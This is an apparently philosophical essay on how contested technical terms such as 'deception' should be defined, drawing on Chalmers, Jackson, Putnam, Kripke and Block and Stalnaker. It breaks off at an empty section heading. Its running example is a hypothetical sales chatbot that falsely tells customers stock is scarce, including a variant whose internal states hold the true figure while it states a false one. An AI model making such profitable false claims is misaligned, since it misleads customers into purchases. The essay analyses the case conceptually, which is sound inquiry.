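# Defining Contested Technical Terms by Explanatory Purpose: Does the Ordinary Meaning Survive?

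## What it means to define a contested word

A contested technical term is a word that specialists need to use precisely, even though they, and often the public, disagree about what it covers. "Poverty", "disease" and "segregation" are long-standing examples, and "deceptive" and "dangerous capability" are newer ones from artificial intelligence research. Researchers, standards writers and legislators usually respond by writing a definition that suits their own work. Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn something true about deception or poverty from such a definition, or only how one group has decided to use the word.

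Two evaluators test an online shop's sales chatbot, which repeatedly tells customers that only two units of a product are left when the warehouse holds forty. One evaluator uses a functional definition of deception, under which a system deceives if its messages produce false beliefs that benefit it. The chatbot's training rewarded sales, so she counts sales as a benefit and reports deception. Her colleague uses an intentional definition, under which a deceiver must either intend to create a false belief or disbelieve what its message conveys. He finds no evidence of either and reports no deception. Both have applied their definitions correctly, and they agree about the messages, the stock and the sales. Whether they disagree about anything depends on what they were doing when they wrote their definitions.

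### Reports, stipulations, identity statements and measuring procedures

The sentence "deception is the production of false beliefs for gain" can do several jobs, and its grammar gives no clue as to which.

Someone may offer a definition as a report of usage, a claim that English speakers already use the word this way, and that claim can be false. Hitchcock, in *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, treats it as a hypothesis that should fit the recorded uses and not allow uses that the record excludes. Edwards (1966), in *The Truth and Falsity of Definitions*, found a minority of logicians who did not accept that a dictionary entry can be true or false, because they took entries for phrases without a verb or for proposals about how to speak. He answered that readers supply the missing "means", and that a dictionary exists mainly to state what words do mean, even if people also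 take guidance from it. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, also holds that entries can be true or false, and it is hard to see how lexicographers could correct their mistakes otherwise.

A stipulative definition is a declaration of how a word will be used, and it is neither true nor false of earlier usage. Hitchcock describes it as a commitment by the writer and a direction to the reader, which can be wise or unwise. The person stipulating also needs the standing to do so. An author may stipulate for her own article, and the FBI for the police forces that send it crime figures, but a scholar who wants the whole field to follow her can only recommend a definition (Hitchcock's word is "advocate"). So the first evaluator can fix the sense of "deceptive" in her own report but not in her colleague's.

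Freedom from falsity does not make a stipulation safe. Swartz gives an example from arithmetic, where someone introduces a new operation on fractions, ★, by the rule

m/n ★ p/q = (m + p)/(n + q).

Then 1/1 ★ 2/3 is 3/4. But 1/1 equals 2/2, and 2/2 ★ 2/3 is 4/5. The same expression now has two values, so the definition introduces a contradiction into arithmetic. It fails even though the symbol had no earlier use to conflict with.

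An identity statement, such as "water is H2O", is a claim about what a thing is, and it can be false. Definitions of this kind are traditionally called "real definitions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), finding one requires investigating the things themselves, whereas defining a word's meaning requires studying the word. Chemists rather than lexicographers established that water is H2O.

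Hitchcock doubts that definitions meant to capture a thing's essence form a separate kind. He sees no gain in supposing that water or a bird has an essence, and he would rather read "water is H2O" as a recommendation about how to use "water" within chemical theory. Part of his case is that the same thing can often be defined in more than one way. A triangle is a flat figure with three straight sides, and equally a flat straight-sided figure with three angles. But he still requires the chemist's description to pick out all and only the things that belong to the kind, and a description can fail to do that whether the chemist presents it as a statement of essence or as a recommendation.

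Finally, a measuring procedure is a set of steps that ends in a score or a verdict. The claim that a procedure measures deception can be true or false, though the procedure itself cannot. If someone makes the procedure the definition of deception, that claim becomes true by definition. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something close to this for the whole of science, with a separate concept of length for every way of measuring length, though in 1953 he wrote that he had "created a Frankenstein". Swartz uses intelligence tests to show the problem. If two psychologists each define "intelligence" as the score on their own test, they have no common property to compare results about, and neither can argue that the other's test is worse.

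If the two evaluators each stipulated a meaning for "deception", their reports are compatible, and each could restate the other's finding without changing its content. If both meant to report usage, they may disagree about how English speakers use the word, unless it has two senses. If both meant to say what deception is, they disagree about deception itself, and at least one is wrong.

### Extension, intension and reference

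Philosophers distinguish several things that people usually group together as "meaning" so that they can say more exactly how a definition can go wrong. The word "water" illustrates these distinctions.

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "water" includes the water in taps, rivers and clouds and, on Swartz's account, past and future water as well as present water. A word's intension is a rule that gives its extension for each way the world might be. If the Earth had been drier, "water" would have had a smaller extension but could have had the same intension. Reference is the relation between a word and whatever it picks out, though many writers also use "reference" to mean the extension.

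Two candidate definitions of "water", "the liquid that falls as rain" and "H2O", pick out the same stuff on the actual Earth. If some other clear liquid had fallen from the clouds, the rain definition would have applied to that liquid, and the chemical one would not. The definitions therefore have the same extension but different intensions. The rain description may still be useful, since people can fix the reference of a word with a description that does not give its meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point with the name "Jack the Ripper". Detectives might introduce the name for whoever committed certain murders, but that same man could have lived without killing anyone.

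The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades of adequacy for definitions that aim to fit existing usage. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. It is adequate in sense if it also gives the word the right meaning as speakers understand it. "Water is H2O" passes the first two tests if Kripke and Hilary Putnam were right that the word stands for the same substance in every possible situation. It fails the third because many people understand "water" without knowing any chemistry.

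A definition of deception can look sound for years because nobody has the right counterexample. For ordinary adult swindlers, the functional and intentional definitions almost always agree on which cases count as deception, since people who benefit from telling others falsehoods usually know what they are doing. A chatbot that benefits without knowing would once have been a hypothetical counterexample, of interest to philosophers. Once somebody builds one, the difference in what the definitions mean (their intension) becomes a difference in which actual cases they cover (their extension).

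### What a redefinition can change

When someone redefines a term, the word, its meaning, what it applies to, and the topic (what a discussion or question is about) may each change or stay the same. They do not have to change together.

Sometimes only the word changes, while the thing it names and the subject of the research stay the same. Laboratories had given one gene product in human blood several names, including "thrombin activatable fibrinolysis inhibitor", and researchers struggled to find one another's papers. Hitchcock recounts that in 2015, members of a standards committee recommended that authors always list the official gene name, carboxypeptidase B2, among their keywords.

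The World Bank, by contrast, kept the phrase "extreme poverty" and changed the rule for applying it, from an income of $1.25 a day at 2005 prices to $1.90 a day at 2011 prices. It did so to keep up with living costs and exchange rates, so that its figures would still describe the same hardship. A new threshold can change who counts as extremely poor, but in this case changing the meaning helped to keep the topic the same.

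McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, describe an extreme case of redefinition, in which someone proposes that "justice" should mean shoes. If the proposal caught on, people would use the word to talk about footwear, and every question they used to ask about justice would be as open as before. McPherson and Plunkett contrast this with an ordinary change of view, as when the political philosopher John Rawls revised his theory of justice over his lifetime but was still writing about justice.

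Most redefinitions of contested words fall somewhere between the World Bank's and the shoes, and are much harder to judge. Philosophers disagree about what keeps a topic the same when a word is redefined. Some tie it to the word's intension, others to the function it serves for its users, and others to whether people would naturally report earlier and later speakers as having said the same thing. This matters for the evaluators because people who ask whether a chatbot is deceptive want an answer to the question they asked, and a precise answer to a related one may mislead them.

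### Explanatory and practical purposes

A purpose-relative definition is one chosen to serve a stated aim, and it is judged by that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a boundary commission that wants precision, a supreme court that wants fairness and a chemist who wants accuracy. For contested terms, the most important distinction is between the aim of explaining something and the aim of deciding what to do.

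A definition serves an explanatory purpose when it groups things in a way that helps people explain what those things do. Hitchcock has doubts about essences, but he grants that the chemist's definition of water has this merit. When methane burns, each molecule combines with two molecules of oxygen to form one of carbon dioxide and two of water, so a chemist who defines water as H2O can work out that burning natural gas produces it. Nobody could derive that from "a colourless, odourless liquid that falls to the ground as rain". A concept's explanatory role is what it contributes to explaining some range of facts.

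Some definitions serve a practical purpose rather than a theoretical one. In the early 1970s, Iowa's air-pollution commission had to decide when a smell is legally objectionable. As Swartz relates, it settled on a smell that lasts more than three hours, occurs more than once in three months and offends 30% of at least 30 randomly selected residents. The 30% figure plays no part in any theory of smell. The commission needed a threshold that officials could apply, and a slightly different one would have worked about as well. The FBI's definition of criminal homicide has a similar function. Some 17,000 law enforcement agencies report to the bureau from more than fifty jurisdictions, each with its own criminal code, and without a common definition nobody could add their figures together.

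Both aims bear on the sales chatbot. A manager deciding whether to release the product may sensibly count every profitable falsehood as deception, because customers lose their money whatever happens inside the program. An engineer who wants to know why the falsehoods occur and how to stop them needs to distinguish a program that lacked the stock figures from one that had them and stated something else, because access to the stock records might fix the first but would not help the second. Each may have chosen the best definition for the job, but it would still be an open question whether either definition matches what "deceptive" already means.

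### Four test cases

Four cases put pressure on the rival definitions at different points.

A shop assistant counts forty units in the storeroom, then tells a customer that only two are left so that the customer will hurry. He says something he knows is false and intends the customer to believe it. This is a clear case of lying, and a definition of deception that excluded it would no longer describe what people mean by the word.

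The second case is the firefly. Females of some species in the genus *Photuris* answer the mating flashes of males of other species, then try to seize and eat the males that come close. *Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies* (Lloyd, 1984) reports that one species, *Photuris versicolor*, preys on males of at least eleven other species this way. Biologists readily call these signals deceptive. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females of a related species in a Mexican forest. In 83 of them, a female and a male of the prey species exchanged signals, and 9 ended in a capture. The team measured attraction, attack and capture, none of which requires any view about what a female firefly believes or intends. The low success rate raises a difficulty for definitions based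 on effects, which have to settle whether a signal still deceives when the sender gains nothing from it.

Training made the sales chatbot from the evaluators' dispute more likely to give replies that led to purchases, and "only two left" was one of them. There is no evidence that anything in the program represents the true stock. If the warehouse did hold two units, the chatbot would presumably produce the same sentence, which would then be true.

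The last case is a chatbot whose internal states carry the true figure while it states a false one. Researchers can recover "forty" from the network's internal activity as the chatbot tells the customer "two". This looks closer to the liar, but how much closer is uncertain. A figure can be present in a system without affecting what the system says, and the description so far doesn't establish that the chatbot believes the figure or intends anything by stating a different one.

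An intentional definition clearly includes the liar and, on the evidence given, excludes the sales chatbot. A functional definition can include both, as well as the firefly. The chatbot that contains the true figure is hard to classify under either definition. The answer depends on what counts as disbelief under the intentional definition, and on whether the falsehood benefits the program under the functional one.

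### Four positions

Philosophers have defended four main views of what should settle such cases. The first is that a word's ordinary meaning determines which definitions are true, as shown by how competent speakers would apply the word to fully described situations. The second is that explanatory purpose is already part of the ordinary meaning, so a definition that picks out whatever does the explaining can be true of the word as people have used it all along. The third favors explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact and useful one. Its defenders accept that the new definition may depart from the ordinary meaning and hold that a good enough replacement is worth the departure. The fourth is that the parties should set the disputed word aside, state what they believe about the case in other terms, and see whether they still disagree.

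## The view that ordinary meaning decides which definitions are true

Someone who understands the word "knowledge" can recognize knowledge in a story that never uses the word. The philosophers Frank Jackson and David Chalmers base their account of definition on this ability. They think that people who have mastered a word can usually tell what it applies to once they know enough about a real or imagined situation. These judgments are evidence of what the word means, and a definition of knowledge or deception has to fit them.

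### Verdicts about cases

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, use the kind of story Edmund Gettier made famous. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true, and he has good reason to hold it, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

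Readers can reach this verdict without an experiment or a definition of knowledge. Philosophers had spent four decades trying to define knowledge, and others had offered a counterexample to each attempt. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that the verdicts come before definitions, and that a definition is correct or incorrect depending on whether it agrees with them.

They call a statement of the form "if such-and-such is the case, then Smith does not know" an application conditional. The "if" part has to contain enough information to settle whether the word applies, and it must not use the word itself or a near-synonym (a description of water can't use "aqueous"). When both conditions hold, they argue, the statement is a priori, which means that a person can know it without evidence from experience, because the "if" part already contains all the relevant evidence. "If this glass contains H2O,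 it contains water" isn't a priori, since someone can understand "water" without knowing any chemistry. But if the "if" part also describes where H2O is found, how it behaves and what it looks like, that person could work out that the glass contains water.

Chalmers and Jackson illustrate how full a description might have to be by imagining a person who has suspended all her beliefs about the world and then receives a "virtual world" machine, which stores the complete physical facts and can reproduce any conscious experience. She can point it at any region and learn what the things there are made of, how they move and how they look. She also gets a marker that tells her where and when she is, and an assurance that nothing exists beyond what the machine describes. They think she could then find out whether any given liquid is water. Their claim is about what the meaning of "water" settles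 in principle, since no real person could take in so much information.

### A table for "water"

Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the H2O world, H2O fills the rivers and oceans, and a chemist has made one flask of XYZ. In the XYZ world, the two liquids are swapped.

If the H2O world is the actual one, people who learn all the facts about it will conclude that water is H2O. If they then describe the XYZ world, they will say that its oceans are full of something else and that its only water is in the flask.

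Suppose instead that the XYZ world turns out to be the actual one. The chemists made a mistake, and the stuff in the rivers has been XYZ all along. People would then conclude that water is XYZ. They would say that the oceans in the H2O world contain some other liquid and that only the flask there contains water.

| World taken as actual | What "water" applies to in the H2O world | What "water" applies to in the XYZ world |
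|---|---|---|
| H2O world | H2O, in the oceans | H2O, in the flask |
| XYZ world | XYZ, in the flask | XYZ, in the oceans |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the primary intension of "water", the rule for what the word applies to in a scenario if we suppose that scenario is actual. In each diagonal cell, the word applies to the liquid in the oceans, whatever that liquid is. "The clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers and lakes" is a fair approximation of the rule, although Chalmers and Jackson doubt that any phrase of manageable length captures it exactly. If two liquids filled the oceans in roughly equal amounts, they think we would say there were two kinds of water. If one liquid was dominant and the other occurred in small pockets, we might count only the dominant one as water.

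The secondary intension is the rule for what the word applies to in merely possible worlds once the actual facts have fixed its reference. The H2O world is actual, so the top row gives this rule, and the word applies to H2O in both columns.

The table shows how "water is H2O" can be necessary even though nobody can know it by reflection alone. The sentence is true in both cells of the top row, so there is no possible world in which water is anything else. On the diagonal, it is true in the first cell and false in the second. Someone who knows no chemistry can't tell which row describes her own situation, so she can't work out by reflection that water is H2O. She can still know, without any chemistry, what would follow in each row. For example, she can know the application conditional "If the rivers turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ."

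### What this implies for definitions

The same reasoning applies to "deception is Y", where Y is a proposed definition. The statement is true only if the primary intension of "deception", applied to the actual world, picks out Y. Investigators have to discover the facts about swindlers, fireflies and chatbots, but given those facts, the word's existing meaning determines whether Y is correct. The definer's purpose matters only if the intension refers to it. A regulator may find it convenient to count every false message as deception, but that doesn't make the definition true, because the ordinary meaning of "deception" doesn't refer to regulators' convenience.

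Jackson gives ordinary meaning this authority mainly because it defines the subject. In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* he compares philosophers to bounty hunters. A bounty hunter is interested in the person on the wanted poster, not the poster, but he won't know whom to look for unless he attends to it. Jackson gives the example of a philosopher who announces that, whatever anyone else means, he will call an action free if the agent would have acted differently had she chosen to. He can then easily prove that free action is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens later. But people who were worried about free will learn nothing about what worried them. Similarly, an evaluator who stipulates that deception is the production of profitable false beliefs can easily prove that the sales chatbot deceives, without addressing the original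 question.

Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, considers theorists, such as Ruth Millikan on meaning and Hilary Kornblith on knowledge, who say they care only about what a thing really is, not about the concept of it. He finds their proposals often implausible, because a concept "places constraints on what it picks out". Someone who disregards those constraints may have an excellent theory but no reason to call it a theory of knowledge. Chalmers thinks it makes little substantive difference who is entitled to the word, though, and he generally advises people to stop using it.

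He also sets out the argument from a fact about language to a conclusion about the world. Applied to deception, the argument would be that "deception" means Y, "deception" means deception, and so deception is Y. The second premise can fail, though it looks trivial, because an analysis of one person's use of the word may not hold for another's. The first premise can be hard to establish independently of the conclusion. Finding out what "water" refers to, for example, requires chemistry, so the claim about the word rests on the claim about the liquid. The diagonal avoids part of this difficulty, since people can work out the rule for "water" before they know what the liquid in rivers is.

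### "Deceptive" in the four cases

The method is to describe each case fully without using "deceptive" or near-synonyms such as "misleading", and then ask whether "deceptive" applies. If a reader disagrees with a verdict below, her disagreement is some evidence of how she uses the word.

Suppose the customer believed the shop assistant's lie about the stock. Any competent speaker would say that he deceived her. Now suppose a theorist accepts every detail but denies that the assistant deceived her. Chalmers and Jackson discuss a similar character, who accepts that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it under the name "Mark Twain" but denies that Clemens was Twain. They answer that there is no further fact for this person to be right about. He has only a choice of words to make, and it's clear which choice he should make. The theorist is in the same position.

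The firefly case is less straightforward. Biologists call the hunting female's signals deceptive, and they don't seem to be misusing English. If they mean the word literally, it doesn't require the sender to intend or disbelieve anything, and the intentional definition is false as an account of what deception is. But they could be speaking figuratively, like a gardener who says a plant wants water, or "deceptive" could have one sense for signals and another for people. Biologists' use of the word doesn't show which of these is right, so the example doesn't refute the intentional definition by itself.

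In the case of the sales chatbot, it matters whether the word is the adjective "deceptive" or the verb "deceive". English speakers call a calm sea deceptive without implying that the sea intends anything. In that sense, "only two left" is a deceptive message when the warehouse holds forty, whatever is going on inside the program. "The chatbot deceived her" is harder to accept, since the same sentence about a shop assistant would normally imply that he knew the message was false. (People do say that their eyes deceived them, so even the verb doesn't always carry this implication.) Some speakers would prefer to say that the shop used the chatbot to deceive her, provided that somebody at the shop knew. The two evaluators may therefore each be right about a different form of the word.

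A sensible speaker should ask for more information before saying whether the chatbot that contains the true figure deceives customers. If the program uses the figure of forty to reorder stock, gives it to the manager on request, and says "two" only to customers who hesitate, we might be inclined to say that it deceives them. If the stored figure affects nothing else, the case is much closer to the ordinary sales chatbot. Engineers have to find out which is true, since a definition can't settle it.

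The verdicts still rule out some identity statements. "Deception is any false output" includes some cases that aren't deception and misses some that are. A forecaster who honestly predicts rain for a day that stays dry has produced a false output but deceived nobody. A shop assistant who moves thirty-eight units into the storeroom and then truthfully tells a customer that there are only two on the shelf has deceived the customer. "Deception is a score above 50 on this test" is also wrong, because a faulty test could give an honest system a score of 60. An organization can stipulate either definition for its own reports, but it would be wrong to claim that it had discovered what deception is.

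### Where ordinary meaning leaves room

A word's ordinary meaning can make explanation relevant to how the word should be defined. In the table, "water" applied to whatever liquid was in the oceans, and then to that same substance elsewhere, even in a flask. People who use the word this way already let the underlying make-up of the liquid, which explains how it behaves, decide what else counts as water. So when chemists define water as H2O because that definition explains so much, their definition is also true of the word as people used it before chemistry existed. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt objects that scientists' aims shape the meanings of words such as "gene" much more deeply than this, but Jackson and Chalmers can at least accept definitions that serve an explanatory purpose when the primary intension calls for one.

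In other cases, the ordinary meaning doesn't settle which definition is true. As scientists learned more about the various diseases behind a certain syndrome (a cluster of symptoms that tend to occur together), people began to use "rheumatism" for the syndrome rather than for the diseases. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that the earlier meaning may not have settled whether the word applied to the syndrome or to the most common of the diseases. People could just as rationally have chosen the disease. Similarly, people discovered that "jade" was being used for two different minerals and concluded that there were two sorts of jade, though Chalmers and Jackson think the old meaning may already have supported that conclusion. When the old meaning does leave a question open, people refine the word, partly in response to practical and social considerations, and a definer's purpose can properly count.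 If speakers who knew everything about the chatbot with the hidden "forty" still couldn't say whether it deceives, evaluators could settle the question to suit their work without contradicting the word's existing meaning.

Meanings can also vary from speaker to speaker. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. In Chalmers and Jackson's example, his wife knows only that Neptune is something her husband is looking for. He can know without investigation that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs Uranus, but she can't. To work out what the name applies to, she needs information about his intentions as well as about the sky. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that even the meaning of "water" may vary between a city-dweller who knows it only from taps and a beach-dweller who knows it only from the sea. If the evaluators have slightly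 different primary intensions for "deceptive", each definition could be true of its author's own use of the word.

Chalmers and Jackson set aside speakers who, like Le Verrier's wife, rely on others to fix what a word applies to. This doesn't weaken their argument about water, but it leaves out a common situation with contested terms. A customer who reads that a chatbot is "deceptive" may well take the word in whatever sense the specialists use. When the specialists are the two evaluators, and they disagree, relying on them doesn't determine which sense that is.

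### Whether "deceive" works like "water"

A thought experiment suggests that "deceive" doesn't refer to a hidden nature that all clear cases share. If it did, researchers could discover what deception is the way chemists discovered what water is. In the experiment, neuroscientists find a single brain process, N, that occurs whenever one human being deceives another. A visitor from another planet, with nothing like N in its head, then tells a shopper something it believes is false so that she will believe it, and she does. It would be very odd to deny that the visitor deceived her just because it lacked N. And if an electrode produced N in an honest person while she told the truth, she wouldn't have deceived anyone.

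But Putnam's readers usually agree that a visitor who brought a flask of clear, drinkable XYZ would not have brought water. Experiments have since found that ordinary speakers are less uniform in how they apply "water". The difference suggests that whether "deceive" applies depends on what happens between the parties and what they think, and that deception need not have a single underlying mechanism.

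The same question arises for "believe" and "intend", which the intentional definition uses. The functional definition also mentions false beliefs, at least in the receiver, so anyone who applies it literally to fireflies has to suppose that the male believes something about the flashes he follows. If a belief is any state that plays a certain role, such as guiding action and combining with other information, then engineers could find out whether the chatbot believes that there are forty units by tracing what the "forty" state does. If "belief" instead applies to whatever psychological structure plays that role in human beings, they would also have to show that the chatbot's state is of the same kind. The word being defined, which seemed to have no hidden nature, would then have one because its definition includes "belief". Chalmers expects different states to play different parts of the role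 we associate with belief, in which case no single state would be the belief.

Chalmers and Jackson maintain that the complete physical facts and the facts about conscious experience together settle what people believe. For readers who doubt this, they offer to add facts about beliefs to the description. That would do no harm in the shop assistant's case, but adding "it believes that there are forty units" in the chatbot's case would assume what the evaluators wanted to find out.

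### Whether scientists derive identities from meanings

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker attacked this approach in their 1999 article "Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap", and Chalmers and Jackson wrote their paper partly in reply. The dispute began over consciousness. Chalmers argues that nobody could deduce the facts about conscious experience from the physical facts, so experience is something over and above the physical. As the philosopher Polger points out, this makes the example of water important. If nobody can deduce the facts about water from physics either, the failure to deduce the facts about consciousness does little to show that experience is something over and above the physical.

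Block and Stalnaker think that scientists accept identities because these identities make theories simpler and explain more, without deriving them from the meanings of words. Schwarz clarifies their idea by imagining two theories that attribute the same properties to x and to y. We have to conclude that x is y if each theory describes its object as the planet Venus, but we have little reason to if each describes it merely as some planet. Other cases fall in between. Whoever first realized that the evening star is the morning star probably saw that one planet made for a simpler theory than two. According to Block and Stalnaker, scientific reductions, such as the reduction of heat to molecular motion, usually work this way.

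If they are right, explanatory success can support a definition directly. Suppose that defining deception as "producing false beliefs that benefit the signaller" gave us a simple theory covering swindlers, fireflies and chatbots. That would be a reason to accept the definition as true, even if speakers were reluctant to call some of those cases deception.

Chalmers and Jackson agree that simplicity matters, but they think it helps us find out which world we live in and plays no part in applying a word once we know. Suppose, as in Block and Stalnaker's example of ghost heat, that molecular motion causes everything we attribute to heat, and that a nonphysical substance causes all of it as well. No observation could exclude the second cause, so scientists rule it out because the theory without it is simpler. But if a description of the world includes the statement that there is no such substance,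 it follows without further appeal to simplicity that heat is molecular motion.

Block and Stalnaker give the example of a woman who has never heard of molecules. She receives a complete physical theory and a description of boiling water in that theory's terms. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows the liquid around her is XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson similarly reply that she lacks only the information about where she is in the world the theory describes, which they had already included in their "if" part.

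Block and Stalnaker's deeper worry is that armchair judgments aren't a priori. People who grow up with modern science absorb many theories and habits of reasoning, and these influence what they say about imagined discoveries. To test this, Chalmers and Jackson take a background belief that might justify these judgments, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple, and describe a scenario in which it's false. People can still say what would count as water there. The belief that the world is simple can't justify their verdict, because they are reasoning about a world that isn't. Their upbringing may explain how they acquired the concept, but it doesn't justify the verdict.

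The same test works for deception. Nearly everyone has learned from experience that people who profit from telling falsehoods usually know what they are doing. That experience may well have shaped the word, but it can't justify a verdict about the sales chatbot, because we are told that the chatbot doesn't know what it is doing.

I think the reply succeeds where speakers reach a firm verdict, but it does less to show that they usually will. Block and Stalnaker doubt that knowing a language tells anyone what to say in "all the myriad cases" where a normal assumption about a word breaks down. Chalmers and Jackson object that Block and Stalnaker give no argument for this, and hold that unsettled cases are the exception. But their own evidence comes mostly from words like "water" and "knowledge", where verdicts are unusually firm. A program that profits from falsehoods without knowing anything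 breaks a normal assumption about deceivers. If speakers hesitate over whether it deceives, the simplicity of a theory may reasonably influence how they go on to use the word "deception". Block and Stalnaker could then say that the theory had told us what deception is, while Chalmers and Jackson would say that it had led us to refine the word.

### Whether understanding a word reveals its meaning

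Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis reject a more basic assumption, that people who can use a word have special insight into what makes it apply. Jackson argues that conceptual analysis helps to explain how people sort things into categories, communicate and notice when a meaning has changed, and that even its opponents rely on it in practice. Laurence and Margolis deny all of this, although they accept that intuitions about cases may still be useful in philosophy. If they are right, a person could use "deceptive" perfectly well, and be understood, without any special insight into what makes something deceptive. This doubt is more serious for Chalmers and Jackson than the common complaint that philosophers' definitions keep running into counterexamples. They can easily answer that complaint, since they don't think a word needs an explicit definition.

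Melnyk develops that doubt in detail in *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis*. He accepts that some truths may hold purely because of the content of our concepts, but he questions whether merely having a concept gives anyone access to that content. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, a person has the concept of water if she can think thoughts containing a mental symbol that stands in the right causal relation to water. She needn't know anything about water or the relation. To find out what her symbol stands for, she would have to investigate the world, not just think about imaginary cases.

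Other theories tie a concept to a person's dispositions to apply it and draw inferences with it. These look more promising for Jackson, because people can explore their dispositions by imagining cases. But everyone has some mistaken dispositions. A child may infer that a bird is white from learning that it is a swan, and still have the concept of a swan. So only some of her dispositions can belong to the concept, and Melnyk sees no reason to think she can tell which ones by reflection alone. Similarly, a customer may refuse to call any machine deceptive. Her refusal might reflect what "deceptive" means or a belief that machines have no minds, and she may not be able to tell which.

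Defenders of Jackson can reply that Fodor's kind of theory owes much of its appeal to judgments about imagined cases. Saul Kripke asked his readers to suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel stole the proof. Kripke judged that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, and that the name therefore doesn't simply mean "the person who proved incompleteness". As Chalmers and Jackson observe, he reached this conclusion by considering how a word would apply if the world turned out a certain way. Critics of this method who find his example convincing therefore seem to be using it themselves.

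Melnyk has an answer to this, because he would keep using imagined cases and rejects only the claim that they give us a priori knowledge of necessary truths. Verdicts about these cases would then be evidence, which other evidence might outweigh. That would weaken Jackson's view considerably, because a definition that conflicts with what most speakers say might still be true if their verdicts came from a false belief about the thing.

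To find out, someone could use Chalmers and Jackson's test for background beliefs and ask the customer to suppose that a machine does have a mind, and that it says "two" because it believes there are forty and wants her to hurry. If she now agrees that it deceives her, her earlier refusal came from a belief about machines. If she still refuses, that is some evidence that her meaning excludes machines. The test depends on her understanding "believes" in the same way as the person asking, and people also dispute that word when they talk about chatbots.

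## The view that explanatory purpose is already part of the meaning

People used to say that whales are fish. Most people today would say that those speakers were wrong about whales, not that they meant something different by "fish". If that is right, the meaning of "fish" was never just the rule people followed when they used the word, since biologists could show that nearly everyone was misapplying it.

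Several philosophers have used cases like this to develop theories of meaning on which people often use a word for whatever explains the examples they know, even before they know what that is. A definition chosen later because it explains those examples can then fit the word as people have always used it. Jackson and Chalmers accept this for "water", because its primary intension already depends partly on the underlying make-up of the liquid in the oceans. Others extend the idea to beliefs, genes and marriage, where it is harder to tell whether a better explanation shows what a word already meant or changes what it applies to.

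### Samples and underlying kinds

In the 1970s, Kripke and Putnam gave similar accounts of how a word can apply to something that its users don't understand. Suppose someone points at the liquid in a lake and calls it "water". She means the word to cover that liquid and anything else of the same kind, although she doesn't know what makes two liquids the same kind. Other people learn the word from her, intend to use it for the same thing, and teach it to their children. A speaker who joins this chain centuries later uses the word for H2O, even if she has never heard of the lake or hydrogen. Philosophers call the theory semantic externalism, because what her word applies to depends partly on samples and speakers outside her head.

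Putnam imagined a piece of metal that isn't gold but that Archimedes couldn't have told from gold with the tests he had. If Archimedes had called it gold, he would have been wrong, because he would have been claiming that it was the same kind of metal as other gold, not just that it passed his tests. On the rival theory, a word applies to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Archimedes would then have been right, and later chemists would have changed the meaning of "gold" when they excluded the metal.

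Reiland (2023), in *Meaning change*, defends a view of meaning that fits the externalist account. He thinks people need to grasp very little to know what a word means, so they can give up many of their beliefs about whales without changing the meaning of "whale". He points out that when biologists showed that killer whales are closely related to dolphins, people concluded that killer whales aren't really whales, without anyone having to announce a new definition first.

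But the biology didn't require that conclusion. Zoologists place dolphins in the same larger group as sperm whales, so people could equally have concluded that dolphins are whales too. "Fish" is a harder case, since lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, and Reiland himself notes that biologists may not recognize fish as a natural kind. A sample always belongs to many kinds at once. The liquid in the lake is a drink, a solvent and a compound of hydrogen, so "the same kind" has no definite meaning until something determines which similarity matters. If speakers' interest in explanation determines that, then explanatory purpose is part of the word's meaning.

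### How people come to accept an identity

Water is one of many ordinary things that scientists have identified with something unfamiliar. They found that air is a mixture of gases, that lightning is an electrical discharge and that fire is rapid oxidation. Greek philosophers listed fire among the elements, and many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things take up oxygen, which explained why metals get heavier when they burn. Chemists accepted his account because it explained more than phlogiston did, not because they had reflected on the word "fire".

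This greatly changed how people thought about fire, which they had taken for a substance and now understood as a process. Externalists can say the word still applied to the same thing, because flames in a hearth were among the examples throughout. The new account also corrected some old uses, such as calling the sun a fire, since the sun shines by nuclear fusion.

"Earth" was also the name of a Greek element, but the samples called "earth" turned out to contain many different substances. People have to find out whether a single thing underlies such samples, and they can't guarantee that by intending to refer to one.

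*Hypothetical Identities* (Eronen, 2014) describes identity statements as hypotheses that scientists propose and then test. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves would travel at almost exactly the measured speed of light, and he proposed that light consists of such waves. If it does, the two must share all their other properties. In the 1880s, Heinrich Hertz found that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere just as light does.

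Eronen also gives an example where the tests were unfinished. In 1969, two researchers reported rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light and fired more as the light got brighter. Other researchers later found rare retinal cells that contain a light-sensitive pigment and behave in much the same way. The two groups are very likely the same cells, but when Eronen wrote, nobody had shown that they share all their properties. He adds that two things can occur together in every case without being identical. Every animal with a heart has a circulatory system, but having one isn't the same property as having the other.

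### Otto's notebook

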